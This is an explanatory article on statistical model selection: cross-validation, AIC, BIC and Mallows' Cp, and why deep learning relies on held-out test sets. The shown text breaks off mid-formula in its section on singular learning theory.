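# Cross-validation, AIC and BIC: choosing a model and estimating how well it generalizes

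## How can the data used to fit a model also show how well it will predict?

Cross-validation, Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are statistical methods for choosing among models that differ in complexity. All three address the problem that a model nearly always predicts the data it was fitted to better than new data. Extra parameters tend to widen this gap, so comparing models by fit alone favours the most complex one. The methods were developed in the 1960s and 1970s and are still used daily in statistics, while researchers who train large neural networks mostly rely on test data kept separate from the training data.

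Fitting a model means setting its d parameters so that its predictions match n examples as closely as possible. A loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, measures the mismatch. Training error is the average loss on those n examples. Users of the model care about its generalization error, which is the expected loss on new examples from the same source. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can pass through every point, giving a training error of zero, and still predict the next point badly because it has fit the random variation in the sample. Statisticians call it overfitting when training error falls while generalization error rises.

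Estimates of generalization error are used to choose among candidate models (model selection) and to predict how large the chosen model's error will be (model assessment). Selection only requires the estimates to rank the candidates correctly, but assessment requires the estimated error itself to be accurate.

With plenty of data, the analyst can choose a model and estimate its error by dividing the examples at random into three sets. The analyst fits every candidate to the training set, picks the one with the lowest error on the validation set, and measures that model's error on the test set, which has not been used until then. The test set is necessary because the chosen model's validation error is the lowest of several and therefore a bit optimistic, as teachers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology warn their students. They add that there are seldom enough data for all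 three sets. Suppose there are 100 examples and 25 of them form the test set. If the model misclassifies about 20% of cases, the standard error of the measured rate is 8 percentage points, and perhaps only 50 examples were available to fit the model.

### Leaving out one example, or one fold

Cross-validation uses every example for both fitting and testing, but never tests a model on an example used to fit it. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst sets one example aside, fits the model to the other n − 1, predicts the held-out outcome and records the loss. The analyst repeats this for each example, and the score is the average of the n losses. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst randomly divides the examples into K parts of about equal size, predicts each part from a model fitted to the other K − 1 parts, and averages the losses. Leave-one-out is the case K = n. The analyst usually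 then discards these models and fits the final model to all n examples.

Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey described leave-one-out in a 1968 handbook chapter and wrote that it "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, reprinted their passage and credited them with the first clear general statement of the idea. Before then, statisticians had mostly used leave-one-out to judge a prediction rule whose form was already fixed. Stone also used it to choose the rule. He selected the candidate with the lowest leave-one-out score, then applied leave-one-out again to the whole selection process.

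The survey *Cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) credits K-fold to a 1975 paper by Seymour Geisser, who wanted a method that required less computation than leave-one-out. Geisser had already proposed leaving out several examples at a time in the published discussion of Stone's 1974 paper. Stone conjectured in reply that this was the wrong track and that any optimality theorems in the area would require leaving out one. Practitioners nevertheless adopted Geisser's approach. A theoretical justification for K-fold came much later, when *Beating the Holdout* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) proved that it is on average more accurate than a single held-out set of comparable size.

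### A worked example

We can fit two models to five examples with x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and y = 0, 2, 1, 0, 2. The first ignores x and predicts the mean of y, which is 1 (d = 1). The second is a straight line (d = 2), and least squares gives 1 + 0.2x. The training mean squared error is 0.80 for the constant and 0.72 for the line. The line's training error can't be higher than the constant's, because a line with slope zero is a constant.

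With least squares, the leave-one-out errors can be calculated from a single fit to all the data, so each model doesn't have to be refitted five times. The error on a left-out example equals its residual in the full fit divided by (1 − leverage). Leverage measures how strongly an example's outcome affects its own fitted value. For a straight line, it is 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of x, which here is 1/5 + x²/10.

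| x | y | Line's prediction | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −1.50 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.50 |

Refitting the line without the point at x = 2 confirms the last row. The other four points have a mean x of −0.5, a mean y of 0.75 and a least-squares slope of −0.1. The prediction at x = 2 is 0.75 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.5, which differs from the true value of 2 by 1.5, the same error the shortcut gave.

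The squares of the last column average 2.08. For the constant, every leverage is 1/5, so residuals of size 1 become 1.25 and the squares average 1.25. Leave-one-out therefore reverses the order, with a much lower error for the constant than for the line. The line does worse because its upward slope depends so heavily on the end points that refitting without one of them turns the slope downward. Five points are far too few to establish that x is useless.

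### Why the winner's score is too good

When an analyst uses cross-validation scores to pick a model, the winner's score tends to understate its generalization error. Each score is the candidate's generalization error plus some noise, and the lowest score tends to belong to a candidate whose noise lowered its score. If ten equally good candidates had scores that scattered independently around a common value, the lowest would on average be about one and a half standard deviations below that value. Real candidates share their data, so their scores move together, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

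Stone's remedy was a "two-deep" analysis, now usually called nested cross-validation. The analyst sets one example aside and runs the entire selection on the remaining n − 1, using leave-one-out to score every candidate and then fitting the winner to all n − 1. The winner then predicts the example that was set aside. The analyst repeats this for each example and averages the losses. Different rounds may pick different models, because the average describes the whole procedure of choosing and fitting a model. To get the model for actual use, the analyst runs the selection once more on all the data. The same scheme works with K folds in place of single examples and takes much less computation.

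In the five-point example, the correction is zero. Whichever point is set aside, leave-one-out on the other four still selects the constant, so the two-deep score is again 1.25. The choice is close (1.22 against 1.24) when the point set aside is at x = −1 or x = 1.

The correction raised the score by about 40% for the satellite data in Stone's paper. The data were 27 observations, one per satellite, bearing on the shape of the Earth's gravitational field, and the candidate models were series with the first 1 to 16 coefficients. Leave-one-out picked eight coefficients, with a score of 1.17. The two-deep score, for which the selection is repeated with each satellite left out in turn, was 1.63. The selection was again eight coefficients in 25 of the 27 rounds, and in those rounds the two calculations give identical losses. The whole increase therefore comes from the other two rounds, where leaving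 out Dial or Peole led to the selection of nine coefficients. The leave-one-out score of the selected model can thus be much too optimistic even when the selection changes in only a few rounds.

### Choosing variables before making the folds

The same bias can do far more damage when part of the selection happens before cross-validation begins. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* notes describe a typical case, in which an analyst has 1,000 gene expression measurements for each of 200 people and wants to tell who has cancer. The analyst uses all the data to find the 20 genes most strongly associated with the disease, then runs 10-fold cross-validation on a logistic regression with those 20. Although each fold is held out when the regression is fitted, its data were already used to choose the genes.

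Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman measured how far cross-validation can underestimate error when predictors are first chosen using all the data. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, they generated 50 examples in two equal classes, with 5,000 predictors that were pure noise, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They kept the 100 predictors most correlated with the class labels, then cross-validated a classifier that assigns each example the class of its nearest neighbour. Over 50 simulations, the cross-validated error rate averaged 3%.

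Chance correlations explain the size of the effect. With 50 examples, the correlation between a worthless predictor and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so nearly all of the top 100 out of 5,000 will exceed 0.3 in size. They arise across all 50 examples, including whichever ones the analyst later holds out. The remedy is to repeat the choice of predictors from scratch inside every fold, using only that fold's training examples. According to the textbook, a filter that never uses the labels, such as keeping the predictors that vary most, can be applied beforehand.

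### Which error the score estimates

Even when every step is done inside the folds, it is not entirely clear what the cross-validation score estimates. The score comes from models trained on fewer than n examples, n − 1 in leave-one-out and 90% of them in 10-fold. More data usually help, so the score usually slightly underestimates how well a model trained on all n examples will predict. Arlot and Celisse cite simulations in which the bias of 10-fold was already close to the smallest attainable.

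In the discussion of Stone's paper, Philip Dawid distinguished the risk of the predictor fitted to the observed data from the average risk over all the samples that might have been observed. Testing on fresh data estimates the first. Dawid showed that leave-one-out cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the second, for samples of size n − 1.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved how far apart the two can be for least squares. They assumed that the outcomes follow a linear model with normal noise of constant variance, and took squared error as the loss. The argument is short:

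1. Add any linear function of the inputs to all the outcomes. Every refitted model shifts by exactly that function, so the held-out errors do not change. The cross-validation score therefore depends on the outcomes only through the residuals of the full fit.
2. The true error of the fitted model depends only on its estimated coefficients.
3. In this model the coefficients and the residuals are independent, given the inputs. That is a classical result.

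So, for given inputs, the score carries no information about whether this particular fit was lucky or unlucky. Cross-validating a new set of outcomes drawn at the same inputs would give just as good an estimate of the first model's error. The score instead tracks the average error over training sets. Bates and colleagues extend the result to other common estimates, including the bootstrap, which refits the model to samples drawn with replacement from the data. The distinction matters when d is a sizeable fraction of n. If d stays fixed while n grows, the gap between the average error and the particular model's error shrinks faster than the noise in the score, so it matters little.

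The uncertainty in a cross-validation estimate is hard to measure. The usual interval treats the n held-out losses as independent and divides their standard deviation by the square root of n. But the losses are correlated, because each example is used to test some models and to fit others. In a 2022 paper, Bates and colleagues simulated data with 90 observations and 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet had proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of the resulting variance. Bates and colleagues therefore repeat cross-validation on many subsamples to estimate the missing part. Their method shares the name nested cross-validation with the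 two-level procedure that corrects for selection, but its purpose is to get the width of the interval right.

### How many folds

The choice of K, the number of folds, is usually taught as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Course slides from the University of Michigan, for example, state that leave-one-out has the least bias but high variance, and that K = 5 or 10 is a good compromise. The usual explanation for the high variance is that any two leave-one-out training sets share all but one of their examples, so the n fitted models are nearly the same, their errors are highly correlated, and averaging them does little to reduce the variance.

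O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that this explanation does not hold in general. An example affects the score in two ways, through its own loss when held out and through the models it helps to fit. In K-fold, every example has weight 1/n in each of these roles, whatever K is. To a first approximation the variance of the score is therefore

(V + T + 2C) / n,

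where V is the variance of an example's effect when held out, T the variance of its effect through training, and C the covariance of the two. K does not appear. Overlap does make the held-out losses covary, but those covariances add up to (T + 2C)/n for two folds and for n folds alike.

The number of folds affects only the smaller terms of the variance. One of these is the noise from assigning examples to folds at random. Leave-one-out has none of this noise, because there is only one way to leave each example out once. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any K-fold scheme if the variance from sampling the data does not rise as training sets grow.

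They also require that the examples be independent draws from one population and that their order not affect the fit. Each example's influence must converge to the same limit whatever the number of folds. This fails, for instance, if the analyst sets a penalty based on the full sample size and leaves it unchanged for the smaller training sets. Effects that depend on several examples jointly must also be small, which is doubtful for methods that base the prediction at a point on only a few neighbours.

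Earlier evidence fits this picture fairly well. For simple linear regression, Arlot and Celisse reproduce a variance formula that Prabir Burman derived in 1989. With 100 examples and noise variance 1, it gives 0.0244 for two folds, 0.0221 for five, 0.0218 for ten and 0.0216 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out has the lowest variance, but it is less than 1% below that of ten folds. For classification, however, the survey cites experiments by Hastie and colleagues in which leave-one-out usually had a large variance and some intermediate K did best. It also cites simulations suggesting that this depends mostly on how stable the learning method is. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, variance fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out at n = 250, but they used a kernel smoother, a stable method of the kind their theory covers, so the result may not hold for unstable methods. Efron and Tibshirani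 (1997) also wrote that cross-validation's low bias often comes with high variability, but they were comparing it with the bootstrap, so their remark doesn't show which K is best.

The AUC, a common measure for classifiers, is an exception. It is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher score. Ordinary K-fold can compare only pairs within the same fold, so more folds mean fewer pairs and a noisier estimate. Leave-one-out has no pairs to compare because each fold holds a single case.

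When the loss is averaged over single examples and the method is reasonably stable, Stone's old conjecture looks better than the textbook rule. Variance is then a poor reason to stop at ten folds, and limited computation is a better one. Leave-one-out tends to agree with AIC in large samples under suitable conditions, but it needs n separate fits unless a shortcut exists. For a large neural network, even five fits usually take too much computation.

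## How do AIC and BIC choose a model without holding data out?

AIC and BIC require fitting each model only once, to all n examples. Each combines a measure of how well the model fits those examples with a penalty for every fitted parameter. AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data, while BIC approximates how probable the model is given the data, so they can select different models in large samples.

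Both criteria measure fit by the likelihood, which is the probability (or, for continuous outcomes, the probability density) that a model assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation sets the parameters to the values that make it largest. For independent examples the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per example, so minus its average is a training error. If L is the maximized likelihood and logs are natural, then

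AIC = −2 log L + 2d and BIC = −2 log L + d log n,

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value.

### How AIC corrects the log-likelihood

Hirotugu Akaike introduced AIC in 1973 and presented it in a 1974 paper as an alternative to hypothesis tests. He used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a model is from the truth. If g is the true density and f is the model's, the divergence is the average of log g(y) − log f(y) over outcomes y drawn from g. It is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. The average of log g(y) is the same for every candidate model, so the model with the lowest divergence has the highest expected log-likelihood on new data.

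The maximized log-likelihood overestimates that expectation because it scores the parameters on the same examples used to fit them. Cavanaugh and Neath, in *The Akaike information criterion*, work out the excess with two Taylor expansions. Let θ̂ be the fitted parameters and θ₀ the true ones. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of the observed sample and Q(θ) the expected log-likelihood of a new sample of the same size.

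1. ℓ peaks at θ̂, so at θ₀ it is lower, by about D/2. Here D is the squared distance between θ̂ and θ₀, scaled by the curvature of the log-likelihood.
2. Q peaks at θ₀, so at θ̂ it is lower, again by about D/2.
3. ℓ(θ₀) and Q(θ₀) are equal on average, because θ₀ does not depend on the sample.
4. In large samples D has approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d.

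On average, then, ℓ(θ̂) exceeds Q(θ̂) by about d. Subtracting d from the maximized log-likelihood and, by convention, multiplying the result by −2 gives AIC.

The argument requires a regular model, one whose log-likelihood has a single well-curved peak and whose estimates are roughly normal in large samples. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition. The model must also include the true distribution, perhaps with some superfluous parameters. If it doesn't, the excess is generally not d. Kei Takeuchi's criterion, TIC, estimates the excess from the data instead. For example, the excess is 3.5 when an analyst fits a normal distribution with two parameters, the unknown mean and variance, to data from a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails.

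AIC's penalty is also too small when d is a large fraction of n. For linear regression with normal noise, the usual correction adds 2d(d + 1)/(n − d − 1) to the penalty, where d includes the noise variance. With d = 10 and n = 20, this raises the penalty from 20 to about 44.

### Mallows' Cp

In linear regression with a known noise variance σ², the correction takes two lines and no approximation. Fitting d coefficients lowers the expected residual sum of squares (RSS) by dσ², because the fit absorbs some of the noise. When the fitted model predicts fresh outcomes at the same inputs, the errors in its coefficients raise the expected sum of squares by dσ². The RSS is therefore too low by 2dσ² on average. Colin Mallows's statistic, in use since the 1960s, makes this correction:

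Cp = RSS/σ² − n + 2d.

With normal noise, −2 log L is RSS/σ² plus a constant, so Cp and AIC rank the models identically. The correction is still exact when the model omits relevant inputs, because the omission adds the same amount to both sums of squares. So in this case at least, AIC's correction is valid even if the model is false.

### How BIC approximates a probability

In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) took a Bayesian approach and looked for the candidate model that is most probable given the data. This requires a prior probability for each model and a prior density π(θ) for its parameters. By Bayes' theorem, a model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the integral of likelihood × π(θ) over all parameter values. This integral is the model's likelihood averaged over the prior, whereas AIC starts from the maximized likelihood.

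Laplace's method approximates such an integral by treating the log-likelihood as a quadratic around its peak. The integrand is then a bell-shaped curve, and the integral is approximately

L × π(θ̂) × (2π)^(d/2) × det(B)^(−1/2),

where the π in the third factor is the number and B is the matrix of curvatures at the peak. Each example adds to the curvature, so B grows in proportion to n and its determinant in proportion to n^d. The logarithm of the integral is therefore log L − (d/2) log n, plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. Multiplying by −2 and dropping the bounded terms gives BIC. The penalty arises because the likelihood's peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n in each of the d directions, so a shrinking share of the prior lies on parameter values that fit well.

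Schwarz proved this for independent, identically distributed observations from an exponential family, such as the normal, binomial or Poisson distributions. He assumed that the competing models were linear subspaces of the family's parameter space, and that each had a positive prior probability and a prior density over its parameters that was bounded and locally bounded away from zero. He also assumed the same loss for choosing any wrong model.

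BIC's formula does not include the exact prior, which is convenient, but the terms it leaves out do not vanish. Making the prior on one parameter ten times as wide lowers the prior density at the peak tenfold and reduces the log of the integral by another 2.30. At n = 100, that equals BIC's whole penalty for the parameter. So BIC can be a poor approximation to the posterior probability under a particular prior even when it reliably selects the right model in very large samples.

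### One extra parameter

Adding a parameter lowers AIC if it raises the maximized log-likelihood by more than 1, and lowers BIC if the increase is more than half of log n, where n is the number of observations and the log is natural. BIC is therefore stricter when log n is greater than 2, which is true for 8 or more observations.

Suppose that n = 100 and an extra parameter raises the log-likelihood by 1.8. AIC falls by 2 × 1.8 − 2 = 1.6, so it favours the larger model. BIC falls only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 2.30, so here it increases by 4.6 − 3.6 = 1.0 and favours the smaller model. Both preferences are weak. Cavanaugh and Neath give the common rule of thumb that any model within two units of the lowest AIC remains a viable candidate. A BIC difference of 1.0 means that the smaller model is only about 1.6 times as probable as the larger, if the two were equally probable to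 begin with and BIC's approximation is good.

The two models here are nested, meaning that the smaller is a special case of the larger. Standard likelihood-ratio tests require nested models, but AIC does not. For example, AIC can compare a Poisson model with a negative binomial one, provided the likelihoods keep all their constants, which some software drops. AIC can't directly compare a model for y with a model for log y, because their densities are on different scales.

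### Finding the true model or predicting well

Twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding one parameter is approximately z², where z is the parameter's estimate divided by its standard error. AIC therefore keeps the parameter when |z| is larger than √2, and BIC keeps it when |z| is larger than √(log n). The table shows how often each criterion makes a mistake with a useless parameter and with a real effect whose z-statistic averages 2. The last two rows give the expected squared error of the resulting estimate, counting a dropped parameter as an estimate of zero, divided by the expected squared error from always keeping the parameter.

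| | AIC, any large n | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest z that keeps the parameter | 1.41 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Useless parameter: how often kept | 16% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Real effect: how often kept | 72% | 44% | 15% |
| Useless parameter: squared error | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Real effect: squared error | 1.64 | 2.73 | 3.79 |

AIC keeps a useless predictor about 16% of the time, and more data don't reduce that rate. With ten useless predictors that are unrelated to each other, AIC keeps at least one about 82% of the time, against about 2% for BIC at n = 10,000. But BIC is also more likely to drop an effect that is real but small. Dropping an effect with an average z of 2 adds 4 units of squared error, whereas estimating it adds 1, so a forecaster would want to keep it. Such effects are tiny at n = 10,000. An effect with an average z of 2 at n = 100 would have an average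 z of 20 at n = 10,000, and both criteria would practically always keep it.

A criterion is consistent if the probability of picking the smallest correct model tends to 1 as n grows. It is efficient if the prediction error of the model it picks, excluding unavoidable noise, approaches that of the best candidate. BIC is consistent under standard conditions, but AIC is not. Schwarz concluded that AIC could not be asymptotically optimal under his assumptions, and remarked that nobody seemed to have published a proof that it was.

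Ritei Shibata supplied such proofs in 1980 and 1981, under different assumptions. He assumed that the truth has infinitely many parameters, so that no candidate is exactly right, and he judged a criterion by prediction error (Shibata 1989, *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*). AIC is then efficient. Among criteria with a fixed penalty per parameter, only AIC, with its penalty of 2, is always efficient. In this setting, the best number of parameters keeps growing with n, and so do the numbers of parameters in the models that compete for selection. The random error in AIC becomes small relative to the penalties and errors it balances.

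Suppose there are infinitely many uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, whose true coefficients are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The noise variance is also 1, and the analyst must decide how many predictors to include, in that order. At n = 10,000, including about 100 gives the best predictions. The expected AIC is also lowest at about 100, but the expected BIC is lowest at 34. Stopping at 34 instead of 100 makes the prediction error beyond the noise about 60% larger. If only the first five coefficients were nonzero, BIC would nearly always stop at five, while AIC would often add a few useless predictors.

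Schwarz and Shibata were therefore both right, because they made different assumptions about the true system and used different losses. Shibata adds that consistency is a meaningful goal only when the true system is known to be simple enough for one candidate to describe it without error. That is rare in social science or medicine, though perhaps less so in a controlled physical experiment. Cavanaugh and Neath recommend AIC for building a model that predicts and BIC for identifying the most important influences on an outcome. But an influence that BIC drops may still be real. In *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* (1991), David Findley constructed pairs of regression models in which the model with more parameters predicts better, but BIC picks the smaller model with a probability that tends to 1.

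### Can one criterion have both virtues?

In regression, AIC is minimax-rate optimal, meaning that its worst-case error over all the regression functions under consideration shrinks as fast as that of the best possible method. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no consistent criterion can have this property, even if it sets its penalty from the data. Yang also proved that averaging the models by their posterior probabilities, instead of choosing one, is not minimax-rate optimal.

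The conflict arises even with a single parameter. A consistent criterion must let its threshold for z grow without limit as n grows, or it would go on keeping useless parameters. If the parameter's true effect gives it an average z of half the threshold, the criterion drops it with a probability that tends to 1. The squared error from dropping it is the square of that average z, so it also grows without limit. In the units of the table, the worst-case squared error for BIC is about 2.8 at n = 100, 5.2 at n = 10,000 and 7.7 at n = 1,000,000. For AIC it is about 1.65 at every large n.

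Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, object that this proof relies on a contrived sequence of effects, in which the effect shrinks just enough to stay below the threshold each time n grows. If the effect were always slightly above the threshold, say by 10%, the criterion would keep it with probability tending to 1. They propose to disregard the troublesome effects, in which case one criterion can have both properties. They are right that for any fixed effect the problem disappears once n is large enough. But an analyst has one sample of fixed size, and at n = 10,000 the troublesome effects are those with an average z between about 1 and 4. Such effects are not unusual, so the worst case seems worth guarding against.

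Yang's theorem does not rule out a weaker combination. Efficiency concerns one fixed truth at a time, and a criterion can be efficient both when a candidate is exactly right and when none is. Liu and Yang, in *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), choose between BIC and AIC using an index that grows without limit when a candidate is exactly right and tends to 1 when none is. Zhang, Yang and Ding, in *Information criteria for model selection* (2023), describe a "bridge criterion" that achieves this efficiency with a single formula. Its penalty is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, so each further parameter adds less to the penalty than the one before. The criterion behaves like BIC when a small model is right, because the relevant parameters are the early ones, which add the most, and like AIC when the best models are large, because extra parameters then add little.

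### Where cross-validation fits in

Cross-validation penalizes model complexity implicitly. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, took minus the log of the predicted density as the loss. He gave what he called a heuristic argument that if the model is true, the total leave-one-out score approaches −log L + d, which is half of AIC. Shibata showed that if the model is wrong, leave-one-out matches Takeuchi's TIC instead. Leave-one-out therefore makes the right correction in large samples without assuming that the model is true.

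In linear regression, the penalty comes from dividing each residual by (1 − leverage). When leverages are small, the squared leave-one-out error is about the squared residual times (1 + 2 × leverage). The leverages add up to d, the number of coefficients, so the squared leave-one-out errors add up to approximately RSS + 2dσ², which ranks models the same way as Cp.

Leave-one-out shares AIC's inconsistency. In *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (1993), Jun Shao proved that cross-validation becomes consistent if the share of examples held out for validation tends to 1. He called this "a somewhat shocking discovery" because holding out nearly all the examples is the opposite of leaving out one.

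Some arithmetic makes it less shocking. Suppose the analyst averages over many random splits, with t examples for fitting and the other n − t for validation. Errors in the d coefficients add about dσ²/t to the squared error on each held-out example. The training error of the full fit, by contrast, is dσ²/n too low. Multiplied by n, the cross-validation score is therefore about

RSS + (1 + n/t) dσ².

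With leave-one-out, the training size t is almost n and the penalty per parameter is about 2σ², as in AIC. With 10-fold it is about 2.1σ², so 10-fold selects much as AIC does, apart from the noise from dividing the data into folds only once. Consistency requires the penalty to grow without limit, which happens only if t/n shrinks toward zero as n grows. To match BIC's penalty, the analyst would have to hold out about 72% of the examples at n = 100 and 88% at n = 10,000. With so few examples left for fitting, the score would greatly overstate the final model's error, so a split that is good for finding the true model can be bad for estimating how well the final model generalizes.

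Shao's result applies to choosing among linear models when more than one may be correct. Two correct models are hard to choose between because their errors differ only by the small amount that estimating the extra coefficients adds. Yuhong Yang later showed, in *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008), that the requirement is looser for comparing general regression procedures when the error of at least one shrinks more slowly, as data are added, than a correct parametric model's would. The fitting and validation sets can then be similar in size, and sometimes the fitting set can be much larger. Cross-validation can also choose between a linear regression and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and has no obvious d to put into AIC or BIC.

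## Why does deep learning rely on held-out test sets instead?

A neural network, unlike a random forest, has an obvious parameter count d, but AIC and BIC give absurd results with it. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25,557,032 parameters, according to PyTorch's *resnet50* page. Researchers usually train it on labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet lists 1,281,167 of these training images. A model that gives every class a probability of 1/1,000 for every image has no fitted parameters, and its −2 log L is 2 × 1,281,167 × ln 1,000, or 17.7 million. A perfect fit gives every correct label a probability of 1, so its −2 log L is zero and its AIC or BIC equals the penalty.

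| | −2 log L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing (d = 0) | 17.7 million | 17.7 million | 17.7 million |
| ResNet-50 with a perfect fit | 0 | 51.1 million | 359.4 million |

Both criteria therefore rank guessing, which is right 0.1% of the time, above a network that classifies 76% to 81% of new images correctly, depending on how it was trained. A real network doesn't fit perfectly, so its scores would be even worse. Even with a perfect fit, a network would need fewer than 8.85 million parameters to beat guessing under AIC, and fewer than 1.26 million under BIC. AIC's small-sample correction doesn't help, because its denominator, n − d − 1, is negative here.

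### Which assumptions fail

The derivations of AIC and BIC require a regular model. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures the average curvature of the log-likelihood, so the second condition means there is curvature in all d directions of parameter space. Models that fail either condition are singular, including neural networks, mixtures of normal distributions and hidden Markov models.

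Neural networks are singular because their weights can change in some ways without affecting the output. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. In networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it also leaves the output unchanged. The likelihood stays constant as the weights change in these ways, so the Fisher matrix has a determinant of zero. BIC's approximation then fails because it divides by the square root of that determinant, and AIC's chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom no longer applies.

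Both derivations also hold d fixed while n grows, whereas ResNet-50 has about 20 parameters per training image. And if a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its outputs keeps raising the likelihood, so no finite weights reach the maximum that both formulas require.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that d and the training error together are very poor predictors of generalization. They trained a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones, using the same training settings. The network reached 100% training accuracy both times, but its test accuracy was 86% with the true labels and 10%, which is chance, with the random ones. On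 ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels.

AIC and BIC depend only on the maximized likelihood, d and n. These are practically the same in both CIFAR-10 runs, so neither criterion can distinguish a 14% error rate from a 90% one. Older theoretical bounds on generalization error fail too, because they measure a model's capacity by how well it can fit random labels. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the difference either. When Zhang and colleagues turned off both random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy with the true labels fell only from 89% to 86%.

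Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces this behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that is heavier for higher powers of x. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but when the data follow a simple curve, the penalty leads to a simple fit. A very flexible model can thus generalize well if the fitting procedure favours simple solutions among those that fit. Wilson also reports that the marginal likelihood of a residual network, which is the integral that BIC approximates, falls as more labels are altered. The marginal likelihood therefore does differ between true and random labels, and the fault lies in using d to approximate it.

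A preference for simple solutions can even give a guarantee without test data. If a coding scheme fixed in advance compresses a model trained on n examples to C bits, then with high probability its error rate exceeds its training error rate by at most about √(C ln 2 / 2n), leaving out smaller terms. ResNet-50's 97.8 MB file gives a limit of about 15 on this gap, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Compressing the network to 115 kB would lower the limit to 0.5. Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds of this kind for models with billions of parameters, but a large test set measures the error far more precisely.

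### Double descent

Generalization error can also fall as d grows past n. As d increases, the error falls, then rises to a peak about where the model can just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this effect double descent in 2019, and Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues soon found it in modern deep networks.

In linear regression, adding predictors can reduce the error caused by noise in the training data, even though AIC's penalty keeps rising. Suppose there are 100 examples, independent normal predictors with variance 1 and a noise variance of 1. With 50 predictors, the noise in the training data adds 1.0 to the expected squared error. This rises to 10 with 90 predictors and 11 with 110, then falls to 1.0 with 200 and 0.1 with 1,000. With 100 predictors, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and these are often huge because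 they must reproduce all the noise. With more predictors, infinitely many sets fit exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient descent from near zero selects the set with the smallest norm, which spreads the noise thinly over many coefficients. But the smallest-norm solution also shrinks the estimates of the true effects, so a larger model is not always better.

Later work has made double descent look less important in practice. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that one demonstration, on images of handwritten digits, may be an artifact, because the experimenters initialized small and large networks differently and the second descent began exactly where they switched. The effect does seem real in linear regression, random forests and some other models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally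 Valuable* (2025), double descent is not expected with early stopping and generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models. It is still a clear counterexample to using d as a measure of complexity.

### A learning coefficient in place of d/2

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory corrects both criteria. It replaces d/2 with a learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance gets stricter. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's best possible distribution and the one a given setting produces. The volume of settings with K below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. In a regular model, these settings fill an ellipsoid whose width is proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so λ = d/2. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller.

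A tiny network that predicts a·tanh(bx) has two parameters, so d = 2. If the true function is zero, every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is exactly right, and K is roughly proportional to a²b² near these settings. The settings with K below ε form a cross along the two axes. Its area shrinks like √ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. If the true function is tanh(x), only two isolated settings are right, and λ is 1. The correct penalty therefore depends on the true function, which the analyst doesn't know.

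With n examples, the data can hardly distinguish settings whose K is below about 1/n. These settings hold a share of the prior proportional to n^(−λ), so minus the log of the marginal likelihood is approximately

nL₀ + λ log n,

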